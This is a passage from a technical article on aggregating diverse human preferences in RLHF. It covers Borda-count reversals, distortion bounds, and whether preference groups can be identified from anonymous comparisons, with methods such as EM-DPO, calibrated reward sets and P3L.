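| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | – |

The second answer has the highest average utility and narrowly beats the first in direct comparisons, winning 50.2% of them. But the first does better than the second against the third. If the first two answers appear equally often in the dataset, the second ranks above the first when the third makes up less than about 3.7% of the answers, and below it when the third makes up more.

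This reversal would occur even with unlimited data. Each dataset would give an exact estimate of a Borda count, but the two counts would differ because a Borda count, unlike average utility, depends on how often annotators see each answer. The ranking also depends on how random people's choices are. When the three answers appear equally often, the first ranks highest, but halving all the utility differences in the choice formula, which makes choices more random, puts the second above it.

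Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next car. The sample was 45% Republican, 48% Democratic and 7% neither. The researchers estimated each group's utility for each reply from the share of its members who chose it, then calculated the results of pairwise comparisons between replies.

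When every reply was equally common as an alternative, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. It was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people who leaned towards neither party. Moving a fifth of the sampling weight from some replies to others was enough to change which reply had the highest Borda count.

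The example's patterns of disagreement are realistic, but they don't show that anyone was harmed. A respondent who says she is unlikely to buy an electric car is describing her own plans, not asking for everyone to receive that reply. Utilities estimated from shares of replies also depend on the assumed choice model and don't reflect differences within a party group.

The electric-car question is also not typical. Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top reply in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight was enough to alter the ranking. But Shirali and colleagues report that Borda count and average utility agreed on most questions, possibly because the party groups often gave similar replies. Borda count is therefore a reasonable guide on questions where people mostly agree,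 but a developer with only anonymous comparisons may not know which questions those are.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the outcome can get for the average user. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

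In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 4.6, a person picks an answer she values at 1 over one she values at 0 in 99% of comparisons.

Some distortion is unavoidable. For example, suppose one person in 100 values a particular answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 99 value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.0043. At β = 4.6, every pair of answers then splits the vote evenly. The particular answer has an average utility of 0.010, compared with 0.0043 for each of the others, but all the answers have the same win rate. With many answers to choose from, any method will probably miss the best one and so deliver less than half the highest possible average utility.

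Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that, at β = 4.6, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34 if each person gives only one comparison. Several comparisons from the same person could in principle reveal more, but the limit still applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Standard RLHF does worse. With no limit on how far it can move from the starting policy, it picks the answer with the highest Borda count, and its distortion at β = 4.6 is at most about 5.5.

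In practice, RLHF has to stay close to the starting policy, and under this constraint its distortion can grow exponentially with β. The following example adapts the proof to β = 4.6, with a 95% majority and a 5% minority.

| Answer | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority | Average utility | Wins against answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
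| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

A has about four times the average utility of B and beats it in 70% of direct comparisons. But suppose C makes up 98% of the answers in the dataset, and A and B make up 1% each. Only about one pair in 5,000 compares A with B, so their rewards depend almost entirely on how often each is preferred to C. B is preferred to C slightly more often than A is, because the minority nearly always prefer B to C. The fitted model therefore gives B a higher reward than A.

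This would not matter if the assistant could give C, which is best on both counts. But suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and C so rarely that RLHF cannot shift to C without exceeding the limit on how far it can move from the starting model. RLHF can then only shift between A and B, and it shifts to B. Users get an average utility of 0.05 when 0.21 was possible. A similar example with β = 10 reduces average utility by a factor of 500.

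### The reply to the exponential result

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's output, not from RLHF itself. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The team studies a version of RLHF that caps rewards. In a representative case, they find a distortion of roughly β × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparisons to its frequency in the starting model's output. With no mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate.

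B grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. If no answer is more than 1,000 times as common in one place as in the other, B is about 7, and for a ratio of a million it is about 14. The example with answers A, B and C requires a far larger mismatch, because C has by far the highest fitted reward. Most of the change RLHF is allowed to make would go toward making C more common unless the starting model gave C less than once in a trillion answers.

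The reply is therefore convincing about the exponential result, which depends on circumstances that developers are unlikely to meet. But a plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* overstates the theorem when it says that, without a mismatch, RLHF can produce a model "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". The theorem shows only that RLHF's worst case is within a constant factor of the best worst case that any method can guarantee. At β = 4.6, even a method with the best possible guarantee may deliver only 43% of the achievable average.

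A developer can avoid the mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers from the model she is about to train. The mismatch may remain if she reuses comparisons of other models' answers, and it can grow if she later changes the starting model.

The way answers are paired for comparison can also cause problems. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the chance of including one answer in a pair depends on the other. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often.

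Shirali and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation than the worst case, using pairs of chatbot answers and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. One fitted only to choices on which all three types agreed reached 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Ignoring the differences between users therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, although real disagreements may be harder to handle than a dispute about length.

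### What a good average leaves out

Even a method with a distortion of 1 would guarantee nothing for a minority. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a system with people whose preferences differ.

The offensive answer shows that the measure may barely reflect a minority's loss. With utilities rescaled so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the inoffensive answer is worth 0.95 to everyone, while the offensive one is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, an average of 0.90. Choosing the offensive answer therefore lowers average utility only from 0.95 to 0.90, a ratio of 1.06, which would be an excellent result for any alignment method. But the minority's utility falls from 0.95 to 0. Measuring the loss within each group would show this.

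Nash learning would also choose the offensive answer in this case, because that answer wins 56% of comparisons. Its guarantee limits how far the average can fall, but not how much any particular person can lose.

As in the hospital example, perfect knowledge of everyone's utilities would not reliably protect the minority either. The offensive answer has the lower average only because the 10% dislike it so intensely. If they valued it at −3 instead of −10, its average would be 0.6, and a rule that maximizes the average would select it over the other answer's 0.5, even though each offended person would lose seven times as much as each member of the majority gained.

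### Several acceptable answers, one winner

A single ranking can also hide agreement. Some Malaysians would say their country became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others would say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Many people might accept either answer, but a comparison of the two answers still records one as the winner and the other as the loser.

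Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied how often this happens. They wrote prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work, based on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and had three language models answer each one. For each prompt, three participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or not, so they could accept all of the answers or none. The final data contained 963 judgments from 20 participants on 107 prompts.

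On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more of the three judges. Another 21 prompts had exactly one such answer, and one had none. On those 85 prompts, a method that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard at least one other answer that most judges supported.

On a prompt about a village proverb, all three judges accepted an answer that gave practical advice. Two also accepted an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult, but the single-winner rule would drop that answer. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, the rule would keep a practical answer and drop one that explained the tension between national identity and business communication.

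The 79% figure shows that people readily accept more than one answer, but not that they agree on which ones. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If every judgment had been an independent random draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had considered the answers, though the paper presents only a few examples.

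The count of winners is also uncertain, because 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for the most accepted answer. Answers in the first position won on 57 prompts and those in the third on only 14, although the third had majority support on 73. Part of the first position's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they don't present their 20 participants as a national sample. A real reward model would give the runner-up answer a slightly lower score rather than delete it, so a language model trained on the scores could still produce it. How often it did would depend on how strongly training favoured the highest score, as with the medium-length summaries.

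A forced choice between two good answers looks the same in the data as a choice between a good answer and a bad one, so collecting more comparisons or choosing more diverse annotators would not by itself recover the missing information. Asking people which answers they would accept, as well as which they prefer, would let a developer tell the two cases apart. The assistant could then vary its answers, or give both dates and explain the difference.

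## Whether groups with different preferences can be found in the data

A developer has to find out whether groups with different preferences exist before she can serve them. The clustering algorithms described earlier compare users whose answers are labeled with an account number. Many preference datasets lack these labels or contain only one answer from each person, so very different populations can produce the same data.

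### Two populations with the same split

Suppose a developer shows people two answers to a question about a medicine, one with warnings and one without, and half of them pick each. Everyone might be indifferent and picking at random, or the population might be divided, with half picking the warnings 90% of the time and the other half picking them 10% of the time. Asking more people would measure the 50% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these cases. The difference matters because any single default would disappoint half of the divided population, whereas either answer would suit everyone if they were indifferent.

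The developer can separate the two cases by asking each person the same question twice. An indifferent person's two answers agree half the time. In the divided population, a person's two answers agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Answers from two different people agree 50% of the time in both populations.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this comparison into a general measure. It scores the two possible answers as +1 and −1 and defines persistent disagreement as the variance of people's average scores. It proves that this variance equals twice the gap between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with herself. In the divided population the gap is 50% − 18% = 32 percentage points, so persistent disagreement is 0.64. In the indifferent population, persistent disagreement is zero.

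A small test is enough when preferences are strong. If the developer asks 50 people twice, she can expect about 25 matching pairs of answers from the indifferent population and 41 from the divided one. But if the two halves picked their favourite only 60% of the time, their answers would match 52% of the time, and she would need about 2,500 people for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors.

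The method assumes that, given a person's preferences, her second answer is independent of her first. This can fail if she remembers her first answer. If indifferent people remember and repeat their first answer 64% of the time and otherwise pick at random, their answers match 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, the same rate as in the divided population. Stressful or distressing work may also shift raters' preferences over time, a possible problem described in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). Two answers given on the same stressful afternoon could then agree because of the rater's temporary state rather than her lasting preferences. Waiting several days and swapping the order of the answers would reduce some of these effects, though a long wait also gives people time to change their minds.

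### What each kind of data can reveal

Some people may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. A "no preference" button can separate them from people who have a definite preference each time but change it at random. Asking the same question twice cannot separate the two groups, because both groups' answers match half of the time.

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much remains uncertain when each person makes a single anonymous choice. If 70% of people pick one answer, persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the choices could come from people with no preference. Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for fitted reward models. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, the usual kind of estimator generally cannot recover how much the reward difference between two answers varies from person to person.

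| Data collected | What they can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous choice between two answers | The overall split | Whether people differ, and whether they have a preference |
| Two choices by the same person on the same question | The split and the amount of persistent disagreement | How many people have no preference, and what the groups are |
| One choice with a "no preference" option | The split and the share with no preference | Whether the others disagree persistently |
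| Repeated choices plus a "no preference" option | All three quantities | What the groups are |
| One anonymous choice among three or more answers | The distribution of preferences, under assumptions about utility | Who holds which preference |

In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a program could decide, for each question, whether to average out disagreement, personalize the answer or ask people for more information. With only anonymous choices, it did little better than guessing. Adding repeated choices let it identify the questions that called for personalization, and adding a "no preference" option let it identify those that called for more information. It needed both additions to distinguish all three kinds of question.

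The simulation used 512 anonymous choices per question and at most 64 repeated pairs. Even with 64 pairs, the estimate of persistent disagreement has a standard error of up to about 0.125. The questions to average out were only 0.13 from the cutoff for personalizing, so some mistakes are likely. A developer with thousands of questions may therefore have to group similar ones together.

### Why asking twice does not reveal the groups

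Repeated answers from the same person can show that people's preferences differ without showing how they differ. For example, these three populations have the same overall split and the same rate of agreement between a person's two answers.

| Population | Picks warnings | Same answer twice | Warnings three times out of three | Same answer four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half pick warnings 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 82% | 36.5% | 65.6% |
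| 40% pick warnings 99% of the time, 60% about 17% | 50% | 82% | 39.1% | 66.5% |
| 32% always pick warnings, 32% never do, 36% pick at random | 50% | 82% | 36.5% | 68.5% |

A third answer from each person separates the second population from the other two, and a fourth separates the first population from the third. Each extra answer helps because it reveals one more feature of the distribution. The first answer gives the mean, the second gives the variance, and the third shows whether the distribution is lopsided. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) explains that, in general, t answers per person make it possible to estimate the first t moments, the quantities that summarize a distribution's shape.

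If the developer knows there are K types, she needs only a limited number of repeats. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) shows that repeated yes-or-no answers determine the types if each person answers at least 2K − 1 times, so three answers each are enough for two types. If she doesn't know the number of types, she can still estimate how people's choice probabilities are spread out. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that maximum likelihood does this about as well as any method can when there are many people and few answers from each. Extra answers per person reduce the error more than extra people do. Over a wide range, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per person, but only with the square root of the logarithm of the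 number of people.

The answers used to find groups need not all concern the same question. *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) studies types of people whose choices depend on the features of what they see. With at least three observations per person, and some further conditions, the types are identifiable even if their preference vectors are linearly dependent. The simplest such case is two groups with exactly opposite preferences.

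### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask what a developer can learn if each person makes only one choice. They first consider a population in which half the people have one preference vector and the other half have its exact opposite. For any two answers, one half's chance of picking the first equals the other half's chance of picking the second, so the population picks the first 50% of the time on average. This is true whatever the preference vector is, so no number of people or questions would reveal what the two halves want.

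The problem also arises in populations that are not evenly divided. Two equally large groups with opposite preferences have the same effect on anonymous comparisons as the same number of indifferent people would. For example, a population with 30% on each side of a dispute and 40% of some other type looks the same in such data as one with 60% indifferent people and 40% of that other type.

A single choice among three answers can break the tie. Suppose one answer has a full list of warnings, another has one warning, and the third has none. In the half that likes warnings, people prefer the full list to one warning 75% of the time, one warning to none 75% of the time, and the full list to none 90% of the time. The other half has the opposite preferences.

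| | Full list | One warning | No warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that likes warnings | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| Half that dislikes warnings | 8% | 23% | 69% |
| Divided population as a whole | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| Indifferent population | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Every comparison of two answers still splits evenly, but few people pick the middle answer when offered all three, because half the people favour the answer at one end and half favour the answer at the other.

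This inference depends on how warnings translate into utility. If a person's utility rises or falls steadily with the number of warnings, she can't like the middle answer least, so a population of identical people couldn't produce the 38–23–38 pattern. But if a single warning struck everyone as slightly odd, identical people could produce it. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that utility is a weighted sum of known features. They then apply an economics theorem by Fox and colleagues, under which one choice per person among at least three options is enough to determine the whole distribution of preference vectors, provided the number of people is unlimited.

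The theorem also requires that the options vary enough in every feature, that what a person sees not depend on her preferences, and that extreme preferences be rare enough. The second condition could easily fail if users write their own questions, since people who care about medical warnings may ask more about medicines.

Another option is to collect many different comparisons from each person, but Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number needed grows with the number of features. A model with 4,096 features would need at least 4,096 suitably varied comparisons per person. Their proof also assumes that each person's exact choice probabilities are known, and these cannot be determined from one answer to each comparison.

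### When anonymous comparisons are enough

*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that anonymous comparisons of two answers can identify groups, which seems to contradict the result about opposite halves. The proof assumes a population of exactly two types, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry model. If people compare at least five items and the developer knows the exact win rate for every pair, those rates determine both types' utilities and relative sizes, except in special cases that random values would almost never produce.

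The two results are compatible. Two equal halves with opposite preferences are one of the special cases, and Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of preferences, while Zhang and colleagues assume two types. The two-type assumption matters because the evidence for a mixture is a set of win rates that no single set of rewards can reproduce, like the 73%, 73% and 75% in the earlier warnings example. If the developer doesn't know how many types there are, or if individuals don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, other explanations can fit the same rates.

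Populations close to a special case are also hard to analyse in practice. If the opposite groups make up 51% and 49% of people instead of half each, the 50% split in the first example becomes 50.8%. The developer would have to infer everything about the two groups from such small deviations.

Rankings carry more information. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, reports results for a common extension of the model in which people rank a whole list. With ten items, rankings determine up to 24 types except in special cases, which exist once there are six or more types.

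### Sorting people by their answers

Although the data determine the types, a developer still needs a method to find them. Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which doesn't need group labels but does use information about which answers came from the same person. "EM" stands for expectation–maximization, a standard way of fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, in this case each person's type.

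The method starts with several copies of a language model, one per type, and repeats two steps. First, it calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, given all her choices. Then it uses DPO to retrain every copy on all the comparisons, weighting each annotator's data by her probability of belonging to that copy's type, and updates the sizes of the types.

Suppose the current models describe two equally common types, one that picks warnings 90% of the time and one that picks them 10% of the time. After an annotator picks a warning once, the method gives her a 90% probability of being the first type. If she picks warnings on three questions out of four, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If she picks them on two out of four, her data count half towards each model. The clustering algorithms described earlier, by contrast, either link two users or keep them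 separate.

Chidambaram and colleagues first tested EM-DPO on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 opinion questions. Its best model for each country predicted 71% to 77% of choices correctly. A single model for everybody did nearly as well on average, with 68% to 75%. EM-DPO was nearly three percentage points more accurate than the single model for Britain, the smallest group, but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. It separated chosen from rejected answers more strongly than the single model in all four countries.

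The simulation drew each answer separately from the national poll results, so a simulated Mexican's answers reflect Mexican opinion on each question but lack the consistency of a real person's opinions. Real people also differ consistently from others in their own country, which would make the national groups harder to find and less useful to find.

The second test had three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user made only one choice.

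| Accuracy | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models with known types | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option helped the two opposite types, as the theory predicts. But a choice among three options also carries more information than a choice between two, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of identifiability. Even with three options, accuracy stayed far below what was possible when the types were known.

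The developer also has to choose the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues chose it using extensive extra data from each group. A developer who doesn't know the groups couldn't collect such data in the same way. Their procedure selected four types for both datasets, although the second had only three. They warn that the result can depend on the starting point, and that real preferences probably lie on a continuum.

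### How a good overall fit can hide large errors

A developer who skips the search for groups may see no sign that anything is wrong. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone learned weights close to zero. Its predicted choice probabilities were typically off by about 9 percentage points for the whole population but about 25 within each group (the square roots of the reported mean squared errors, 0.008 and 0.06 to 0.07).

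A second simulation varied how much the groups' preferences differed. The error within groups was 1.08 times the overall error when the groups had the same preferences, and 4.32 times the overall error at the largest difference tested. The usual accuracy check therefore becomes less informative as disagreement grows.

The paper proposes that researchers who work on pluralistic alignment disclose four things:

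- which subgroups supplied the data, and in what proportions
- what the model infers about preferences within each subgroup, and with how much uncertainty
- how much the data leave undetermined
- how far the results depend on the assumed mix of groups

The first two are straightforward if the developer recorded who belongs to which subgroup. If she didn't, the second depends on a model of the hidden groups, and the fourth becomes the most useful. For example, she could refit the model with two, three and four types and report whether the assistant would treat anybody differently. The paper claims that anonymous comparisons never determine group preferences, whatever the sample size. The proof by Zhang and colleagues shows that this claim is too broad, but it is right about groups of equal size with opposite preferences.

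### Matching the spread of opinion

A developer can also aim just to reproduce how much people disagree, without trying to find the true groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train a set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 80% of annotators prefer an answer without warnings to one with them, reward functions with 80% of the weight should score it higher.

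This requires several people's judgments on each pair, but not their identities. The training method adds one reward function at a time, fitting each to the disagreement that the earlier ones fail to reproduce. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but that a fairly small set can come close. The number of reward functions needed is inversely proportional to the permitted squared error, so halving the typical error takes up to four times as many. In their experiments, the sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function, which can only assign 0% or 100% to each side.

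Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many different populations fit the same percentages, and they don't claim to recover the real one. Suppose half the users want warnings and half want a formal tone. In one calibrated set of two reward functions, one favours formal answers with warnings and the other favours casual answers without them. In a second set, one favours casual answers with warnings and the other favours formal answers without them. Both sets reproduce the two 50% splits. If the developer uses the first set and a new user asks for warnings, the assistant will also become formal, even if everyone who wants warnings prefers a casual tone.

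Calibration also treats every choice as a fixed preference. In the indifferent population, half the annotators pick each answer by chance, so a calibrated set gives half its weight to reward functions that favour warnings and half to ones that oppose them, even though the population contains no such groups.

Another theorem shows that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population and lose little calibration. Halpern and colleagues want to exclude extreme views that most annotators would strongly reject. But this criterion measures how often a reward function disagrees with people, not whether its view is harmful. A consistent minority of 5% that disagrees with everyone else on every question could be excluded, and removing its reward function would change the percentages by only about five points.

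### Personalizing from an anonymous crowd

Anonymous data can still help a system adapt to one person if that person answers a few questions. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called P3L, designed for machines that act, such as robots and self-driving cars. The crowd compares pairs of recorded behaviours, and nobody records who made which comparison.

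P3L first trains a network to summarize each behaviour as a list of numbers, without using the crowd's choices. For each comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's numbers from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. One direction might run from slow to fast driving. Because some users will want the opposite of what others want, the method keeps both ends of each direction as possible preferences. A new user then makes a few comparisons, and the system gives more weight to the directions that best predict her choices.

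This avoids the identification problem because the system never has to work out which groups were in the crowd. It learns little from the crowd's choices, because reversing a choice only reverses the sign of a difference, and principal component analysis uses squares and products of the differences, which stay the same. The choices can affect the directions only through the average difference, which is zero in a population of two opposite halves. The system uses the crowd's data mainly to learn how behaviours can differ, and it learns what the new user wants from her own answers.

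P3L therefore does not replace the user's preferences with a hidden group's, but it also gives her little of the usual benefit of pooling. For example, if most people who like fast driving also dislike changing lanes, P3L does not use that pattern to predict what she wants.

Kalra and colleagues report that P3L took much less computation to train and predicted new users' preferences more accurately than variational preference learning, which needs annotators' identities. P3L also worked for users whose preferences lay outside the range in the crowd data. The tests used control tasks with a few built-in objectives, such as driving fast, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. People may differ in many more ways about a chatbot's answers, and a few questions would then cover less of what matters to them.

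### Whether demographic labels can stand in for types

If hidden types are hard to find, a developer might use characteristics that people can report, such as gender, age or politics. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these characteristics predict judgments of AI answers. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings.

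After adjusting for the other characteristics, men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 rated them 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they most likely describe changes in the odds of giving a higher rating. If so, a similar man has a 45% chance of rating an answer above some level of toxicity when a woman has a 50% chance, and a similar Black participant has a 59% chance of rating it above some level of emotional awareness when a White participant has a 50% chance.

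People within each group still disagreed widely. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants. If gender or politics explained most of the disagreement, people of the same gender or politics would agree much more closely. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise rather than stable differences, but the study can't show how much because participants did not rate the same answer twice.

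PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's feedback on chatbots, surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. It included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, but few participants came from the Global South. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted participants' descriptions of how an AI model should behave by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, mentioned by 49% of people, and no other value reached 25%. People disagreed about some qualities. For example, of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% opposed it.

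The largest demographic differences were substantial. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a helpful or friendly manner. People with graduate degrees were 11.9 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty, and people from Germanic Europe were 21.4 points more likely to do so. Latin Americans were 13.3 points less likely to ask for truthfulness.

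Even so, these labels are weak predictors of what any one person wants. About 23% of all respondents asked for a friendly manner. If there were equal numbers of men and women, a gap of 12.5 points would mean that roughly 17% of men and 29% of women asked for it. Most people of either gender did not mention it, so the best guess about any man or woman would be that they did not.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these regressions as exploratory. They used the same replies to select the characteristics and to estimate their effects, which tends to exaggerate the differences. Two people who coded the same replies agreed only moderately. Someone who doesn't mention truthfulness may take it for granted, so groups that mention different things may still want the same things.

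Such a label can be a weak stand-in for preferences, as the divided population shows. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men belong to the half that picks warnings 90% of the time, while everyone else picks them 10% of the time. A model for each gender would predict that women pick warnings 58% of the time and men 42%, which is far off for every individual. The two predictions account for only 4% of the persistent disagreement. The developer would learn much more from three of a person's answers about warnings than from her gender.

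Persistent differences in preference also don't have to follow social groups or deep values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2025) identifies response style as one source of disagreement among annotators. A person may prefer short answers for years for reasons that have little to do with gender or politics.

Labels are more useful for checking a model than for building it. A developer can compare the model's accuracy for women and men to see whether it serves one group worse, even though gender is a poor guide to any individual's preferences. But this check covers only characteristics that somebody recorded. For example, the people who most want warnings may be those who once had a bad reaction to a medicine. If nobody asked about that, the model could fail them even though its accuracy looks equal for every recorded group.

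## What a system should do for groups that want different things

A developer who has found groups with different preferences still has to decide what the system should do for them. The system can present several views to everyone, adapt its answer to each user, or reproduce the population's mix of views. Sorensen and colleagues call these options Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Each is vulnerable to different pooling errors, so estimates good enough for one can be useless for another.

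### Three kinds of pluralism

The Overton window is the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic system includes every reasonable answer in its response. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A developer could find these answers by surveying people and keeping each answer with at least a set level of support.

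For this purpose, the developer has to know how many people hold a view, but not who they are. Putting users in the wrong groups does no harm if the totals stay right, but pooling can change the totals. Suppose a view needs at least 10% support to be included, and 20 of 100 patients want warnings about medicines. If pooling replaces the preferences of 12 of them with the majority's, measured support for warnings falls to 8% and the system leaves that view out. Estimating each user's preferences separately can create a false balance if noise lifts a fringe view over the minimum. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but then any error in the totals reaches the user directly.

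An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, produced such responses by using one model to merge the outputs of others that represented different communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train one small model to cover several views by itself.

A steerable system can faithfully adopt a chosen perspective, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a single user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats personalization as a form of steerable pluralism. Steering depends heavily on knowing who holds which view. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical case, a model swaps the percentages of two equal groups but still gets the overall split right. An Overton-pluralistic answer would be unaffected by that error, but a system that steered towards each group's supposed favourite would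 give four people in five the wrong answer. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a system can also reduce varied people to a stereotype if its groups are too broad.

A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as the target population would. Researchers can use one to simulate a population or test survey questions before asking real people. Partial pooling can distort the distribution even while it improves the estimate for each person. In the earlier example, users' tastes for answers without warnings have a mean of +1 and a variance of 1, so 16% of users want warnings. After each user makes 20 comparisons, the noise in that user's own estimate also has a variance of 1.

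| What the developer counts | Variance | Users who appear to want warnings |
|---|---|---|
| True tastes | 1 | 16% |
| Separate estimates | 2 | 24% |
| Partially pooled estimates | 0.5 | 8% |

Estimating each person's preferences separately exaggerates how much people disagree, because the estimates are noisy. Partial pooling moves everyone's estimate towards the mean, which hides half of the minority. To get the right spread, a developer has to estimate the variance of people's tastes directly instead of counting individual estimates.

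Alignment training can also change the distribution of a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers before and after this training with people's answers to opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and larger for less similar ones. The distance from American survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. The distance fell in only one comparison, from 0.60 to 0.44 for GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, but the researchers could not confirm that they had matching versions of the model from before and after training. All of these models date from early 2024 or before.

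Matching a population's answers is a poor goal for advice. If an assistant matched those 100 patients' answers to questions about a medicine, it would give each patient the warnings 20% of the time, whether or not the patient wanted them.

The developer also has to decide whose judgments define success, whichever kind of pluralism she chooses. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. A response could cover every view that is common in a country and still omit one that most people in a small community hold.

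### Rules for one shared answer

Some decisions need one answer for everybody, like the hospital's default for questions about medicines. Suppose 80% of patients dislike warnings, 20% want them, and the hospital knows how much each group values each possible answer. Write u_g(y) for the average utility of answer y to group g, and p_g for the group's share of the patients. The hospital could then follow one of three rules:

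- Average utility: choose the answer with the highest Σ p_g u_g(y).
- Worst-off group: choose the answer with the highest min_g u_g(y).
- Largest regret: choose the answer with the lowest max_g [b_g − u_g(y)], where b_g is the most that group g could get from any available answer.

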